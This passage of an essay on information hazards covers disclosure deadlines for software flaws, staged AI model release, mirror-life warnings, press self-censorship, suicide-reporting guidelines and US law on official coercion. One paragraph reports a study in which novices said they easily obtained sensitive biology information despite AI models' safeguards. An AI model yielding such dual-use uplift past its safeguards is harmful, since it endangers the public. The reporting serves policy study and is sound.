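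The government nevertheless said the case had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen thought that most people still believed scientists had to apply for a licence. The next scientist who objects would have to sue before applying, and might wait years to publish. A paper in a journal inside the European Union might not formally need a licence, even though people anywhere could read it within minutes.

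Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, proposes a licence that lets a scientist send findings only to selected recipients. This would give health officials what they need while keeping the details from most other people. Enemark concedes that sharing findings this way would do less for a scientist's career than publishing them. To be fair to scientists, the scheme would therefore need something like Breit's promise of a dated paper and public acknowledgement.

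The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent committee that scientists could consult during a project. In October 2014 the government rejected the idea, saying its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Scientists with doubts about their projects therefore still have no independent body to ask.

### Software flaws and the ninety-day deadline

Computer security has a norm that avoids one problem with the bird flu pause, which was that someone had to decide when to end it. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's makers and gives them a deadline. When the deadline passes, she publishes the details, even if the makers have done nothing. Before this became common, many companies ignored such reports or threatened the people who sent them, and some researchers responded by publishing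 flaws at once.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they release a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the makers get only seven days. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but does not describe the flaw.

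The norm works with thousands of researchers because each of them has to do little to follow it. Whoever finds a flaw keeps the credit, and a company that delays too long is embarrassed when the flaw becomes public. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained that this looked less like a matter of principle than an attempt to catch it out, and that customers might suffer. Google then added a 14-day grace period for fixes that were nearly ready. But if every company could get an extension by asking, the deadline would no longer put pressure on any of them.

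Disclosure deadlines suit software flaws because the makers can usually fix them quickly. The vaccine result could follow a similar rule, but with a deadline of years, because redesigning and testing a vaccine takes much longer. A weapon design has no fix, so a deadline would only delay the harm.

AI is now straining the norm by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. In 2025 volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a widely used video program, complained after Google's AI found a flaw in its support for a video format from a 1990s computer game. They had to fix it, unpaid, before a deadline set by Google. People also use AI to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, which led the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, to stop paying rewards for reports in January 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws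 in important software, and that makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them.

Suppose a small team can fix five flaws a month and an AI system reports 60 at once. By a 90-day disclosure deadline, the team has fixed 15, and the other 45 become public while attackers can still use them. A longer deadline would give the team more time, but if an attacker's AI can find the same flaws within a month, waiting also leaves users exposed without knowing it, which is a reason to shorten the deadline. The best solution is to fix flaws faster. Finders could send a tested fix with each report, as FFmpeg's maintainers asked Google to do, or pay for the work.

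### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria's mirror-image molecules, so the bacteria could spread widely among people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that making one would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody attempt it and that funders refuse to fund such attempts, but they wanted work on mirror-image molecules for medicine to continue.

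Some of them gave up their own plans, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to draw the line. The American policy of July 2026 banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which made part of the voluntary norm a condition of government grants.

The warning was an attention hazard, and it came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Publishing was still reasonable because nobody could make the bacteria yet, and a secret warning was unlikely to persuade funders around the world. The scientists also spoke up before anyone had a result to publish. Fouchier and the board argued over a finished paper that had taken a team years, whereas a biologist who avoids mirror cells gives up only a possible future project. But the norm hasn't faced a hard test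 yet. As the technology improves, more laboratories will be able to make a mirror cell, and the first to do so could become famous.

### Staged release of AI models

AI developers can release a system in stages and watch for misuse before going further. OpenAI made this approach well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and released their own copy of the full-size model.

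GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Even so, delaying its release gave researchers some time to study how to detect machine-written text. It also showed that one developer can't hold back a model for long if others know how to build it.

Later developers kept their models on their own servers, where they can monitor use and withdraw access. Sharing the model file is riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked it within about a week. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This approach combines staged release with coordinated disclosure, and it works only while other developers lack comparable models.

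AI may also weaken norms in biology by enabling more people to use dangerous findings. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests with expert scores. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

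The study had only 57 participants and tested them on written and computer tasks, so it doesn't show that they could have done the laboratory work. But it used models from 2025, and newer ones are considerably better. The models also often did better alone than with a novice's help. If many more people can understand or rediscover a hazardous result, an agreement among a few dozen virologists protects much less.

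### Trade secrets and information hazards

An AI company that withholds a finding may be protecting the public, its profits or both. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size and training methods out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. Few companies are that frank, and outsiders can't check a company's explanation without seeing what it withheld.

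Navaie's 2026 proposal for AI safety research tries to make such claims checkable. A committee would decide whether to withhold a finding. It would include the lead scientist, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. The members would have to state in writing

- who could misuse the material and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether removing details or limiting access would be enough
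- how much to release
- when to reconsider.

The committee should not approve a restriction if any of these is missing. For each approved restriction, a public log would list the kind of material withheld, the level of restriction, the date for reconsidering it and the names of the members who signed. Anyone could object that the restriction was too broad, that the committee wasn't independent or that the date had passed.

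Named reviewers risk their reputations if they approve a weak excuse for secrecy. The date for reconsideration resembles the deadline for disclosing a software flaw, but is less strict because the committee can keep the finding secret. That seems right for a finding with no fix, though a company could renew the restriction indefinitely if nobody outside challenged it.

The proposal's main weakness is that it applies the same levels of restriction to dangerous information and commercial secrets. A company could use one of these levels mainly to keep its training methods from a competitor, and the log might not show this. The log should therefore record whether each restriction is for safety or commercial reasons, and the committee should reject the safety reason if the first two answers describe no plausible misuse. Companies could also replace the outside expert with their own safety teams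 when the necessary knowledge is proprietary. Navaie would still require a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, but one outsider may struggle to challenge a company that controls all the evidence.

Few companies will adopt these rules on their own. Navaie points out that a laboratory that pays for outside checks may fall behind competitors that don't. Conferences could enforce the rules by refusing safety papers that don't follow them, and funders could spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to disprove important claims. Refusing papers would penalize those who don't follow the rules, as Breit's agreement with journal editors did, but it would have little effect on a company that never submits its findings to a conference.

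Some information is both a trade secret and a hazard, so a company's commercial motive for withholding it doesn't prove that the danger is false. A useful test is whether the company will show the material to people who can judge the danger but won't compete with it, such as an independent evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. Refusing would make the safety claim less believable, although the company would still be free to keep the material as an ordinary trade secret.

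## Social disapproval and restraint by the press

A profession's rules bind only its members. A journal can reject a microbiologist's paper, but it cannot stop a newspaper columnist, a hobbyist with a website or a retired engineer who has noticed a weakness in the power grid from publishing. Persuasion and social disapproval can influence all of them, because they work through conscience and reputation.

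*Keeping Sensitive Information Out of the Hands of Terrorists Through Self-Restraint* (Schneier, 2011) lists four kinds of system that societies use to protect themselves from a dishonest minority. Moral systems reward and punish people from within, and reputational systems do so informally from outside. Rule-based systems are formal and consist mostly of laws, and technological systems include walls, door locks and cameras. A scientist might keep a result to herself because she would feel guilty if somebody used it to kill people, because her friends would think less of her, because her grant forbids sharing it, or because the data are on a secure computer that blocks copying.

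Suasion uses the first two kinds. Journal review rules fall between reputation and formal rules, since editors write them down and can reject papers, but no court enforces them. Schneier, who writes about computer security, thinks societies put most of their effort into laws and technology. He drew up the list for a forthcoming book, and it got him interested in a proposal that relied almost entirely on conscience and shame.

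### Boyd's proposal

The proposal came from Boyd, an analyst at a defence contractor. He thought that new laws against publishing unclassified information would be unconstitutional or useless, but that people who published it recklessly should face some social penalty.

He wanted professional societies and influential people to present restraint as a civic duty for scientists, journalists and everyone else. Even people who dislike secrecy sometimes accept such a duty. Daniel Ellsberg held back four volumes of the Pentagon Papers because they dealt with negotiations that he didn't want to disrupt. Three researchers who wrote about radiological terrorism mentioned an attack that could kill several hundred people, and then added, "We will not describe it." (That kept the details from terrorists but told them there was something to look for.)

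Boyd also wanted formal channels for people to report weaknesses to the government without making them public. In 2005 ABC News used undercover students to test security at research reactors on 25 university campuses. Six weeks before the broadcast, it told the universities and the government what it had found so that they had time to improve security, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

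In the harshest part of the proposal, Boyd wanted the public to stigmatise people who recklessly spread sensitive information. He thought this would be easier because many of them were "unattractive figures whose writings betray their intellectual vanity". In a footnote, he admitted that he had co-written an article describing several new terrorist plots.

He accepted that journalists had to expose government incompetence, and that this occasionally meant revealing secrets. He proposed that before publicizing a security weakness, they ask whether anyone could fix it in time and whether they could alert the government another way. If nobody could fix it soon, he saw little to gain from publicity.

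In support, he cited an argument based on a study of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves who see a steering-wheel lock move on to the next car. But they can't tell which cars have Lojack, so it reduced theft in general. If terrorists can't tell which ports can detect a smuggled bomb, the uncertainty may deter them everywhere. A published list of the gaps would send them to the weakest port.

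That is a good reason not to publish the list, but Boyd's test would also rule out some useful criticism, because publicity can stop a bad purchase years before anyone can fix the underlying weakness. He complained about official reports on the failings of radiation detectors at ports, because nobody could fix those failings quickly. But Congress also learned from those reports that it might be paying for equipment that didn't work, and in 2011 the government abandoned a costly new generation of detectors.

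Boyd's private channels also have no deadline like the one in computer security. The nuclear regulator took four years to act on a public report, and a private report would have put it under even less pressure.

Sometimes it is unclear who is imposing the restraint. Boyd was encouraged by the case of Sean Gorman, a George Mason University graduate student who had mapped America's fibre-optic network from public sources. At the urging of government officials, the university allowed only general summaries of the work to be published. Boyd describes this as private citizens acting voluntarily, but the university made the decision, and a student who needs its degree can't easily refuse.

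### Those who already comply

Schneier didn't think the proposal would work. He doubted that it was possible when people publish from all over the world, and he didn't accept that publishing ideas for attacks was harmful.

Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, was more sympathetic, but FAS's *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information* makes the more damaging objection that, in most cases, the people likely to respond to such an appeal have probably already accepted it. A campaign for restraint would then mostly address people who are already careful, while those who enjoy revealing secrets would carry on.

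Boyd answered that even a small reduction in irresponsible talk would be worth having. Whether he is right depends on the kind of hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 publishers already keep quiet about some danger and that each of the other 20 has a 20% chance of printing something about it. On average, four reports will appear. If a campaign persuades five of the 20 to keep quiet too, the average falls by a quarter, to three, but the chance that at least one report appears falls only from 99% to 96%.

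Social disapproval that reduces press coverage without stopping it helps with an attention hazard, such as the repeated alarm that al-Zawahiri noticed. It would do almost nothing to protect a weapon design unless practically everyone complied, because a single report is enough to reveal the design.

A reader of Schneier's post pointed out that public shaming, like official censorship, can confirm that information is accurate and useful. A private telephone call avoids this problem but doesn't warn other authors.

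### The American press in the Second World War

American journalists almost fully complied with voluntary censorship between 1942 and 1945. In December 1941 President Roosevelt appointed Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, as director of censorship. Price accepted only after assurances that he would work directly for the president and that press censorship would remain voluntary.

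His office issued its first code for the press in January 1942. It listed subjects, such as troop movements, ship sailings and weather forecasts, that editors agreed not to mention unless an appropriate authority released the news. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1942) called keeping useful information from the enemy "the responsibility of every American", much like Boyd's idea of civic duty.

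Price's staff couldn't cut a story or punish its author. They could publish the names of those who broke the code, and the Justice Department could prosecute under the Espionage Act. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the press and broadcasting divisions had only 16 people each at the end of 1942, and Price relied on "shame and suasion". He persuaded the columnist Drew Pearson and the *New York Times* reporter William Laurence to keep quiet about the atomic bomb. Eleanor Roosevelt received a stern letter for describing the weather in her newspaper column.

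Sweeney (2001), in *Secrets of Victory*, found that no print journalist and only one radio journalist deliberately broke the code after learning of it and understanding its purpose. This count leaves out accidental breaches and stories that the code didn't cover. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the strength of the Japanese fleet before the Battle of Midway, which implied that Americans were reading Japanese naval messages. The paper hadn't broken the code, which didn't yet cover enemy ships in enemy waters, but the government tried to prosecute. Japan apparently never noticed the clue, though Hanyok (2002), reviewing Sweeney's book, says that the navy's efforts to punish the *Tribune* increased the risk that it would.

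The system had several advantages that Boyd's would lack. Almost every editor wanted the same side to win, and Price had to persuade only newspapers and radio stations. The rules were short and specific. A former journalist, he refused to use the code to protect officials from embarrassment. In 1943, Pearson was about to broadcast that General Patton had slapped a soldier suffering from shell shock. Price disliked the story but said he had no authority to stop it, because it revealed no military secrets.

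Under the Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943), a station that received an unreasonable request from anyone outside the office could appeal directly to it, and the office wanted stations to do so more often. But the code also made the office responsible for removing foreign-language broadcasters it judged a danger to the war effort.

Even this careful system did harm. Time magazine complained early on that the code covered all news of arms production, so the public might never learn whether Roosevelt's plan to build 60,000 planes in a year was failing. The 1943 edition allowed progress reports on general categories such as planes and tanks. Hanyok also reports Sweeney's view that Roosevelt abused the limits on photographs of him and news of his travels, which helped him hide his poor health from voters during the 1944 election.

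Near the end of the war, the press kept quiet about the balloon bombs Japan was sending across the Pacific, so that Japan wouldn't learn whether they were arriving. Price asked the military to release at least a partial warning, but the navy refused. In May 1945, one of the bombs killed a woman and five children who found it while on a picnic in Oregon. The silence may well have discouraged Japan from sending more, but it also left the people most likely to come across a bomb unaware of the danger.

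American editors have continued to hold back stories in peacetime, sometimes with serious harm to the public. The *New York Times* learned that the National Security Agency was eavesdropping on Americans without warrants, but held the story for more than a year, through the 2004 presidential election, partly because officials urged it to. When the paper published the story in December 2005, it left out some sensitive details, so it could probably have told voters about the programme earlier without revealing them.

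### British defence notices

Britain has had a voluntary system of press restraint, in peace and war, since 1912. The Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee keeps five notices describing the kinds of military and intelligence information it asks editors to take care not to reveal. An editor unsure about a story can call the committee's secretary, a retired brigadier, who consults the department concerned and suggests changes such as blurring a face.

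The DSMA Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the secretary as having no powers "except those of argument and persuasion". An editor can reject all or part of the advice. The secretary has no valid reason to advise silence merely to prevent political or official embarrassment, or to protect information that is already widely known. According to the DSMA Committee's *How the system works*, the committee has a chairman, 17 members from the media and four from government departments. Officials can't issue a new notice without the media members' consent, so an agency can't add a subject on its own just because it has something to hide.

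The committee's chairman is a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, which also pays the secretary. A 2015 review recommended an independent chair, but the government refused because it thought this might turn an advisory committee into one that settled disputes. Editors who disagree with the secretary's advice can publish anyway, so they have little need to appeal. But following the advice doesn't protect them from prosecution under the Official Secrets Act.

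The DSMA Committee's summaries (2025, 2026) record 111 requests for advice in the year to April 2026. Officials made 44, journalists 40 and members of the public 27. These figures show that people use the system, but not how often editors took the advice or whether it prevented harm. All discussions with the secretary are confidential, and freedom of information law doesn't cover the committee, so outsiders can't easily check whether officials kept to the rule about embarrassment.

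The committee admits that the system has "never been wholly effective", because some small British publishers have always ignored it. The system also has no influence over foreign newspapers and websites. It can stop a broadcaster from showing an agent's face by mistake, but it couldn't contain a weapon design that somebody was determined to publish.

### The twelve-year silence

In 1984 members of a religious cult poisoned 751 people with salmonella in The Dalles, Oregon. Boyd writes that officials feared copycats and asked the *Journal of the American Medical Association* not to describe the method for twelve years, and that the editors agreed. His only source is *Betrayal of Trust*, a 2000 book by the journalist Laurie Garrett. The journal published the investigators' account, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), about thirteen years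 after the attack, which fits Garrett's story but doesn't confirm it.

If the embargo happened as she says, it is hard to tell whether it prevented any attacks. The poisonings were never a secret, and Gary Perlstein, a terrorism expert at Portland State University, described them in a book in 1991. He said in HeraldNet's *Bioterror attack haunts town* that they got little national attention because the town was remote and the attackers belonged to a fanatical fringe group. With so little attention, they might have inspired few imitators whatever the journal had done.

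The delay also had a drawback. The 1997 paper drew attention to how hard it is to investigate a deliberate outbreak, and public health officials elsewhere might have recognised another one sooner if they had been able to read the full account in the 1980s. A private briefing would have given health departments much of this benefit without making the account public, provided that none of them leaked it.

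### Guidelines on reporting suicide

Researchers have measured the voluntary norm on reporting suicides much better than other voluntary information norms. Prominent, detailed news reports of suicides can lead to more suicides, which researchers call the Werther effect after a novel by Goethe. The reports count as an information hazard because they are true and can cause harm. Many countries now have guidelines that ask journalists to leave out certain details and mention where people can find help.

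The best-known case is Vienna, where newspapers in the 1980s gave dramatic coverage to one kind of suicide, and such deaths became more common. In mid-1987, an Austrian suicide prevention association gave journalists guidelines and campaigned for newspapers to follow them. Newspapers began to print short reports or none, and suicides and attempts of that kind fell by about 80% from the first half of the year to the second.

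The fall was large and sudden, but the numbers were small and the researchers had no similar city for comparison. The association had also acted when the problem was unusually bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck later studied suicides of all kinds across Austria over several decades. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates how far the figures departed from their earlier trend once the guidelines came in. They estimated that Austria had 81 fewer suicides a year (95% confidence interval 13 to 149), at a time when about 2,000 Austrians a year were dying by suicide. The fall was clearest in regions where newspapers cooperated closely.

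*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries, including the Austrian study, to compare reporting and suicide rates before and after each country adopted guidelines. It gives the changes as ratios, where 1 means no change. A ratio above 1 for reporting means that more reports followed the guidelines, and a ratio below 1 for suicides means fewer deaths.

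| Outcome | Studies | Ratio, after to before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 | 1.30–1.88 |
| Reports that leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 | 1.15–1.53 |
| Reports that don't blame a single cause | 10 | 1.16 | 1.02–1.33 |
| Suicide rate | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84–1.11 |

If 45% of reports left out the method before the guidelines, a ratio of 1.33 would raise this to about 60%. That is a meaningful change for advice that journalists can mostly ignore. Scotti Requena and colleagues found no clear change for the other ten recommendations they examined, though many of the estimates were imprecise.

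The effect on deaths remains unknown. A ratio of 0.97 means 3% fewer suicides, but the interval runs from 16% fewer to 11% more, and the three studies' results differed widely. Scotti Requena and colleagues say that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. These three studies alone can't establish that, but separate evidence that detailed reports are dangerous makes it plausible.

All 15 studies compared the same place before and after, so other changes could explain some of the results. One of the three that measured deaths, *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*, examined Canadian efforts from 2018 onwards, and most of its later period fell during the coronavirus pandemic. Scotti Requena and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original studies, also couldn't measure how hard each country had promoted its guidelines, which they suspect matters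 a great deal. Results were comparatively good in Australia and Austria, where journalists were closely involved, and weaker in Canada, where some journalists opposed the guidelines.

Many news articles break voluntary guidelines on reporting suicide. Utterson, Daoud and Dutta (2017), in *Online media reporting of suicides*, checked a month of British online articles against guidelines from the Samaritans, a charity, and found that 199 of 229 broke at least one. An article could fail merely by not mentioning sources of help, but giving too much detail about the method was also among the most common faults.

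Partial compliance with advice on reporting suicide can still be useful, because the danger grows with the number and prominence of the reports. Journalists can also replace a harmful story with a helpful one, and *Media Exposure of Suicidal Behaviour*, which draws on six earlier reviews, recommends stories about hope and recovery. Nothing similar is possible for a weapon design. The suicide research shows that persuasion can change what journalists print, at least when they help to write the advice, but it provides little evidence about whether persuasion can keep a secret from a terrorist.

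### Informal taboos

Price's code and the British notices list the subjects editors should be careful about, but many taboos are never written down. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on an online forum, complains about one such taboo in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members work on preventing catastrophic pandemics and are reluctant to discuss anything that might be an information hazard.

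According to the post, even senior people disagree about what is hazardous, and they can't easily correct a newcomer without explaining the hazard. Newcomers therefore defer to senior people without understanding their reasons. An unnamed researcher quoted in the post says junior people fixate on a "gospel" of approved ideas, such as stockpiling protective equipment, and neglect other promising defences.

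Secrecy also makes the approved ideas hard to defend. According to the post, good respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost $8 billion a year, not counting storage. A government would want to know which threat justified that expense, and advocates who won't describe the threat are asking officials to take it on trust. An unnamed mentor says in the post that this has already made people outside the movement suspicious.

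The evidence for all this is thin. It consists of the author's own experience and quotations from unnamed people, with no survey or count of how many projects suffered. Several biosecurity researchers commented on a draft, which suggests that people in the field at least recognised the complaint. One funder replied that information hazards were only one cause of the secrecy. The funder's own organisation also shared little because explaining decisions took time and because openness might affect its donor relations and public image. These ordinary reasons for keeping quiet are easily mistaken for safety reasons when nobody has to say which applies.

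A vague taboo gives people the same incentives that led the official to classify nearly everything. If colleagues might shun the microbiologist for a remark but never for her silence, she will avoid the whole subject. Another reader of Schneier's post concluded from this argument that "Everything is eventually secret." That is an exaggeration, because people also gain credit by publishing, but newcomers without an established reputation are likely to be the most cautious.

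Stigma can also fall on people whose criticism is useful. Boyd complained about government auditors as well as reckless hobbyists, although the auditors' second investigation finally forced the nuclear regulator to act. His remark about vanity adds to this problem, because a vain person can be right about a security weakness. If critics of an agency know that people will question their character before checking their claims, some will keep quiet, and the agency's mistakes will last longer.

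Someone who loses standing this way usually has nowhere to appeal. A broadcaster in 1943 could ask Price to overrule an unreasonable request, and an author can take a rejected paper to another journal. But a young researcher whom senior colleagues consider careless may notice only that invitations and grants have stopped coming, and may never learn which remark caused this.

The forum post suggests a written guide to what is hazardous, a secure forum, and a hotline that newcomers could text with questions. The guide would have to stick to broad categories of information to avoid becoming an attention hazard itself. The hotline would give quick answers, but if the same few senior people ran it, newcomers would still be deferring to them. It would be more useful if newcomers could get a second opinion from someone who doesn't control their funding.

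## When official persuasion becomes coercion

A colleague who asks a microbiologist to hold back her vaccine paper can hurt her reputation if she refuses. An official who makes the same request may also be able to cut off her grant or have her prosecuted, so she may comply even if he mentions neither. Her decision then looks voluntary, and the government does not have to defend the restriction in court.

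Many official requests are harmless. In 1992 congressional leaders urged the *Washington Post* not to reveal a secret bunker under a West Virginia hotel, meant to shelter Congress after a nuclear attack. Boyd recounts that the editor thought the story "posed no grave danger to national security or human life" and printed it. American courts have tried to distinguish requests like this from threats.

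### The legal test

The test comes from the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people's morals, which could recommend prosecutions but couldn't ban books or punish anyone. The commission sent a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, lists of publications it considered unsuitable for people under 18, including the novel *Peyton Place*. In the first notice, it wrote that police chiefs had the list and that "The Attorney General will act for us in case of non-compliance." A policeman usually visited soon after each notice to ask what Silverstein had done. The firm, which received at least 35 notices, stopped selling the listed titles and returned unsold copies to the publishers. The state's attorney general later conceded that several of them weren't legally obscene.

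The state argued that the commission had only advised booksellers. The Court agreed that Silverstein could have ignored the notices without breaking any law, but it held that his compliance "was not voluntary", because people don't lightly disregard officials who hint at prosecution. It also let four publishers sue, even though the notices had gone only to distributors. A distributor loses little by dropping a few titles and may never go to court.

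In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a much more powerful official. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, offered its members insurance through some of those companies. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo told executives of Lloyd's of London at a private meeting in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. She then published letters that encouraged all the insurers and banks she regulated to review their ties with the NRA.

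The justices ruled unanimously that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a view as forcefully as she likes, but she may not use the state's power to suppress it, directly or through somebody else. Her conduct is coercive if, seen in context, it "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Some of the NRA's insurance was illegal, as three companies admitted when they paid fines of between $1.3 million and $7 million. Vullo could pursue those violations, but she still could not use them to suppress the NRA's opinions.

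Lower courts usually consider the official's tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened and whether she mentioned consequences. No single factor decides the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes a fine line between attempts to "convince" and attempts to "coerce".

For dangerous research, the most useful signs of coercion are these:

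- The official has power over the listener, such as control of her funding or licence.
- He states or implies a penalty for refusing, or a reward for agreeing.
- He makes the request in secret.
- She has no safe way to refuse.

Courts don't usually consider whether an official's request was secret. Secrecy can be innocent, because a public request to suppress a paper would draw attention to it, but it also stops other people from noticing a threat. The best evidence of whether it is safe to refuse is what happened to people who refused. The journal that published the milk paper over the health department's objections doesn't seem to have suffered for it, and British editors face no penalty for rejecting the defence notice committee's advice.

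### What *Murthy* left undecided

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court had a chance to say more. During the pandemic, federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and others had contacted them about election rumours. Two states and five users sued. An appeals court held that officials had broken the First Amendment by coercing or "significantly encouraging" the companies to remove posts. (False claims are not information hazards, but the same rules would apply if officials wanted a company to remove a true and dangerous one.)

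The Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) reversed that decision by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to the court order they wanted. They had to show that a particular official was likely to cause a particular company to restrict one of them in the near future. The companies had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun to restrict the plaintiffs before most of the officials' messages, and those messages had become much less frequent by 2022. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had done anything wrong, or whether strong encouragement without a threat can be unlawful.

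Dorf on Law's *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) argues that the opinion sheds some light on when official persuasion becomes coercion. This seems partly right, since evidence that a company used its own judgment also suggests that nobody coerced it. But a company can have its own reasons and still give in to a threat.

*Murthy* makes secret requests especially hard to challenge. Suppose an official telephones a journal, which then drops the vaccine paper. The microbiologist may never hear about the call. Even if she does, the editors can point to their 2003 statement, which already allowed them to reject papers they considered too dangerous. She would have to show that the call caused the rejection. To get an order against future calls, she would also have to show that another one was likely.

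Later rulings have been mixed. In May 2025 Judge Beryl Howell relied partly on *Vullo* when she struck down a presidential order against the law firm Perkins Coie. The order had told government contractors to disclose their business with the firm. The government appealed. The appeals court in New York dismissed the NRA's own suit in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The judges held that Vullo had qualified immunity. This protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, so an official who coerces someone in a new way may not have to pay.

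### Cryptography from 1977 to 1981

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers about cryptography papers that scientists planned to present at Cornell University that October. He warned that publishing such work might break the export rules that Daniel Bernstein later challenged in court. He wrote from his home as an ordinary member and didn't mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own initiative, and a Senate committee agreed after investigating.

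His letter worried people anyway. Stanford's lawyer told Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, that the university would defend him but couldn't go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers himself at Cornell while they stood beside him, because a long court case could have ruined a young scientist's career. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the inventors of the RSA cipher stopped mailing copies of their paper for several months while lawyers considered the rules.

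Meyer personally had no power over these scientists, and nobody prosecuted those who went ahead. If he really acted alone, he was not speaking for the government, and no court would have called his letter official coercion. But he mentioned a legal penalty and concealed the one fact that would have helped his readers judge how seriously to take the letter.

The penalty was probably unconstitutional too. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the export rules, as applied to scientists' publications about cryptography, were an unlawful prior restraint. The scientists didn't learn of this advice until a congressional committee revealed it in 1980, so for two years the government let them worry about a rule that its own lawyers didn't expect courts to uphold.

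The NSA also used legal force. In April 1978, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders at the NSA's request to George Davida and to four inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, who had designed a voice scrambler. Anyone who disobeyed the orders risked prison. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October, after the inventors had publicized their cases.

The orders were short-lived, but they changed how academics understood a polite request from the NSA. When its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then invited them to discuss voluntary limits, they knew the agency could get a secrecy order against a patent application and had just done so twice. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his research. He refused because he feared the agency would then control what he could publish.

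The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of academics and an NSA lawyer to find a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. If an author disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances, only two of them chosen by the NSA, would give advice, but the author could still publish regardless of what the committee or the agency said.

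This was persuasion by most of the signs. The terms were public, refusal carried no penalty, and outsiders could contradict the agency. The main threat was that Congress might pass a law if scientists didn't cooperate. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists in January 1982 to expect a "tidal wave" of public anger if they did nothing about the loss of technology to the Soviet Union. Threatening to ask Congress for a new law is milder than threatening to use an existing power, because Congress can refuse and scientists can argue against the bill.

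Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought the NSA had not shown that open research did harm, and that banks and other businesses needed that research to protect their computers. He expected even voluntary review to discourage people from entering the field. He wrote that the agency should do its job by staying ahead of others, as Ridenour had advised about nuclear science in 1946.

He was right that the benefits of open cryptography would be large, since it now protects most online payments. His fear of a chilling effect is harder to assess. Many cryptographers never sent in their papers, and the field grew quickly. But a company that depended on government business was less free to refuse. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large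 government contractor, complied. The NSA did not need to threaten Xerox, because the company could see that refusing might offend an important customer. A reviewer then passed a copy of the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### The student's fibre-optic map

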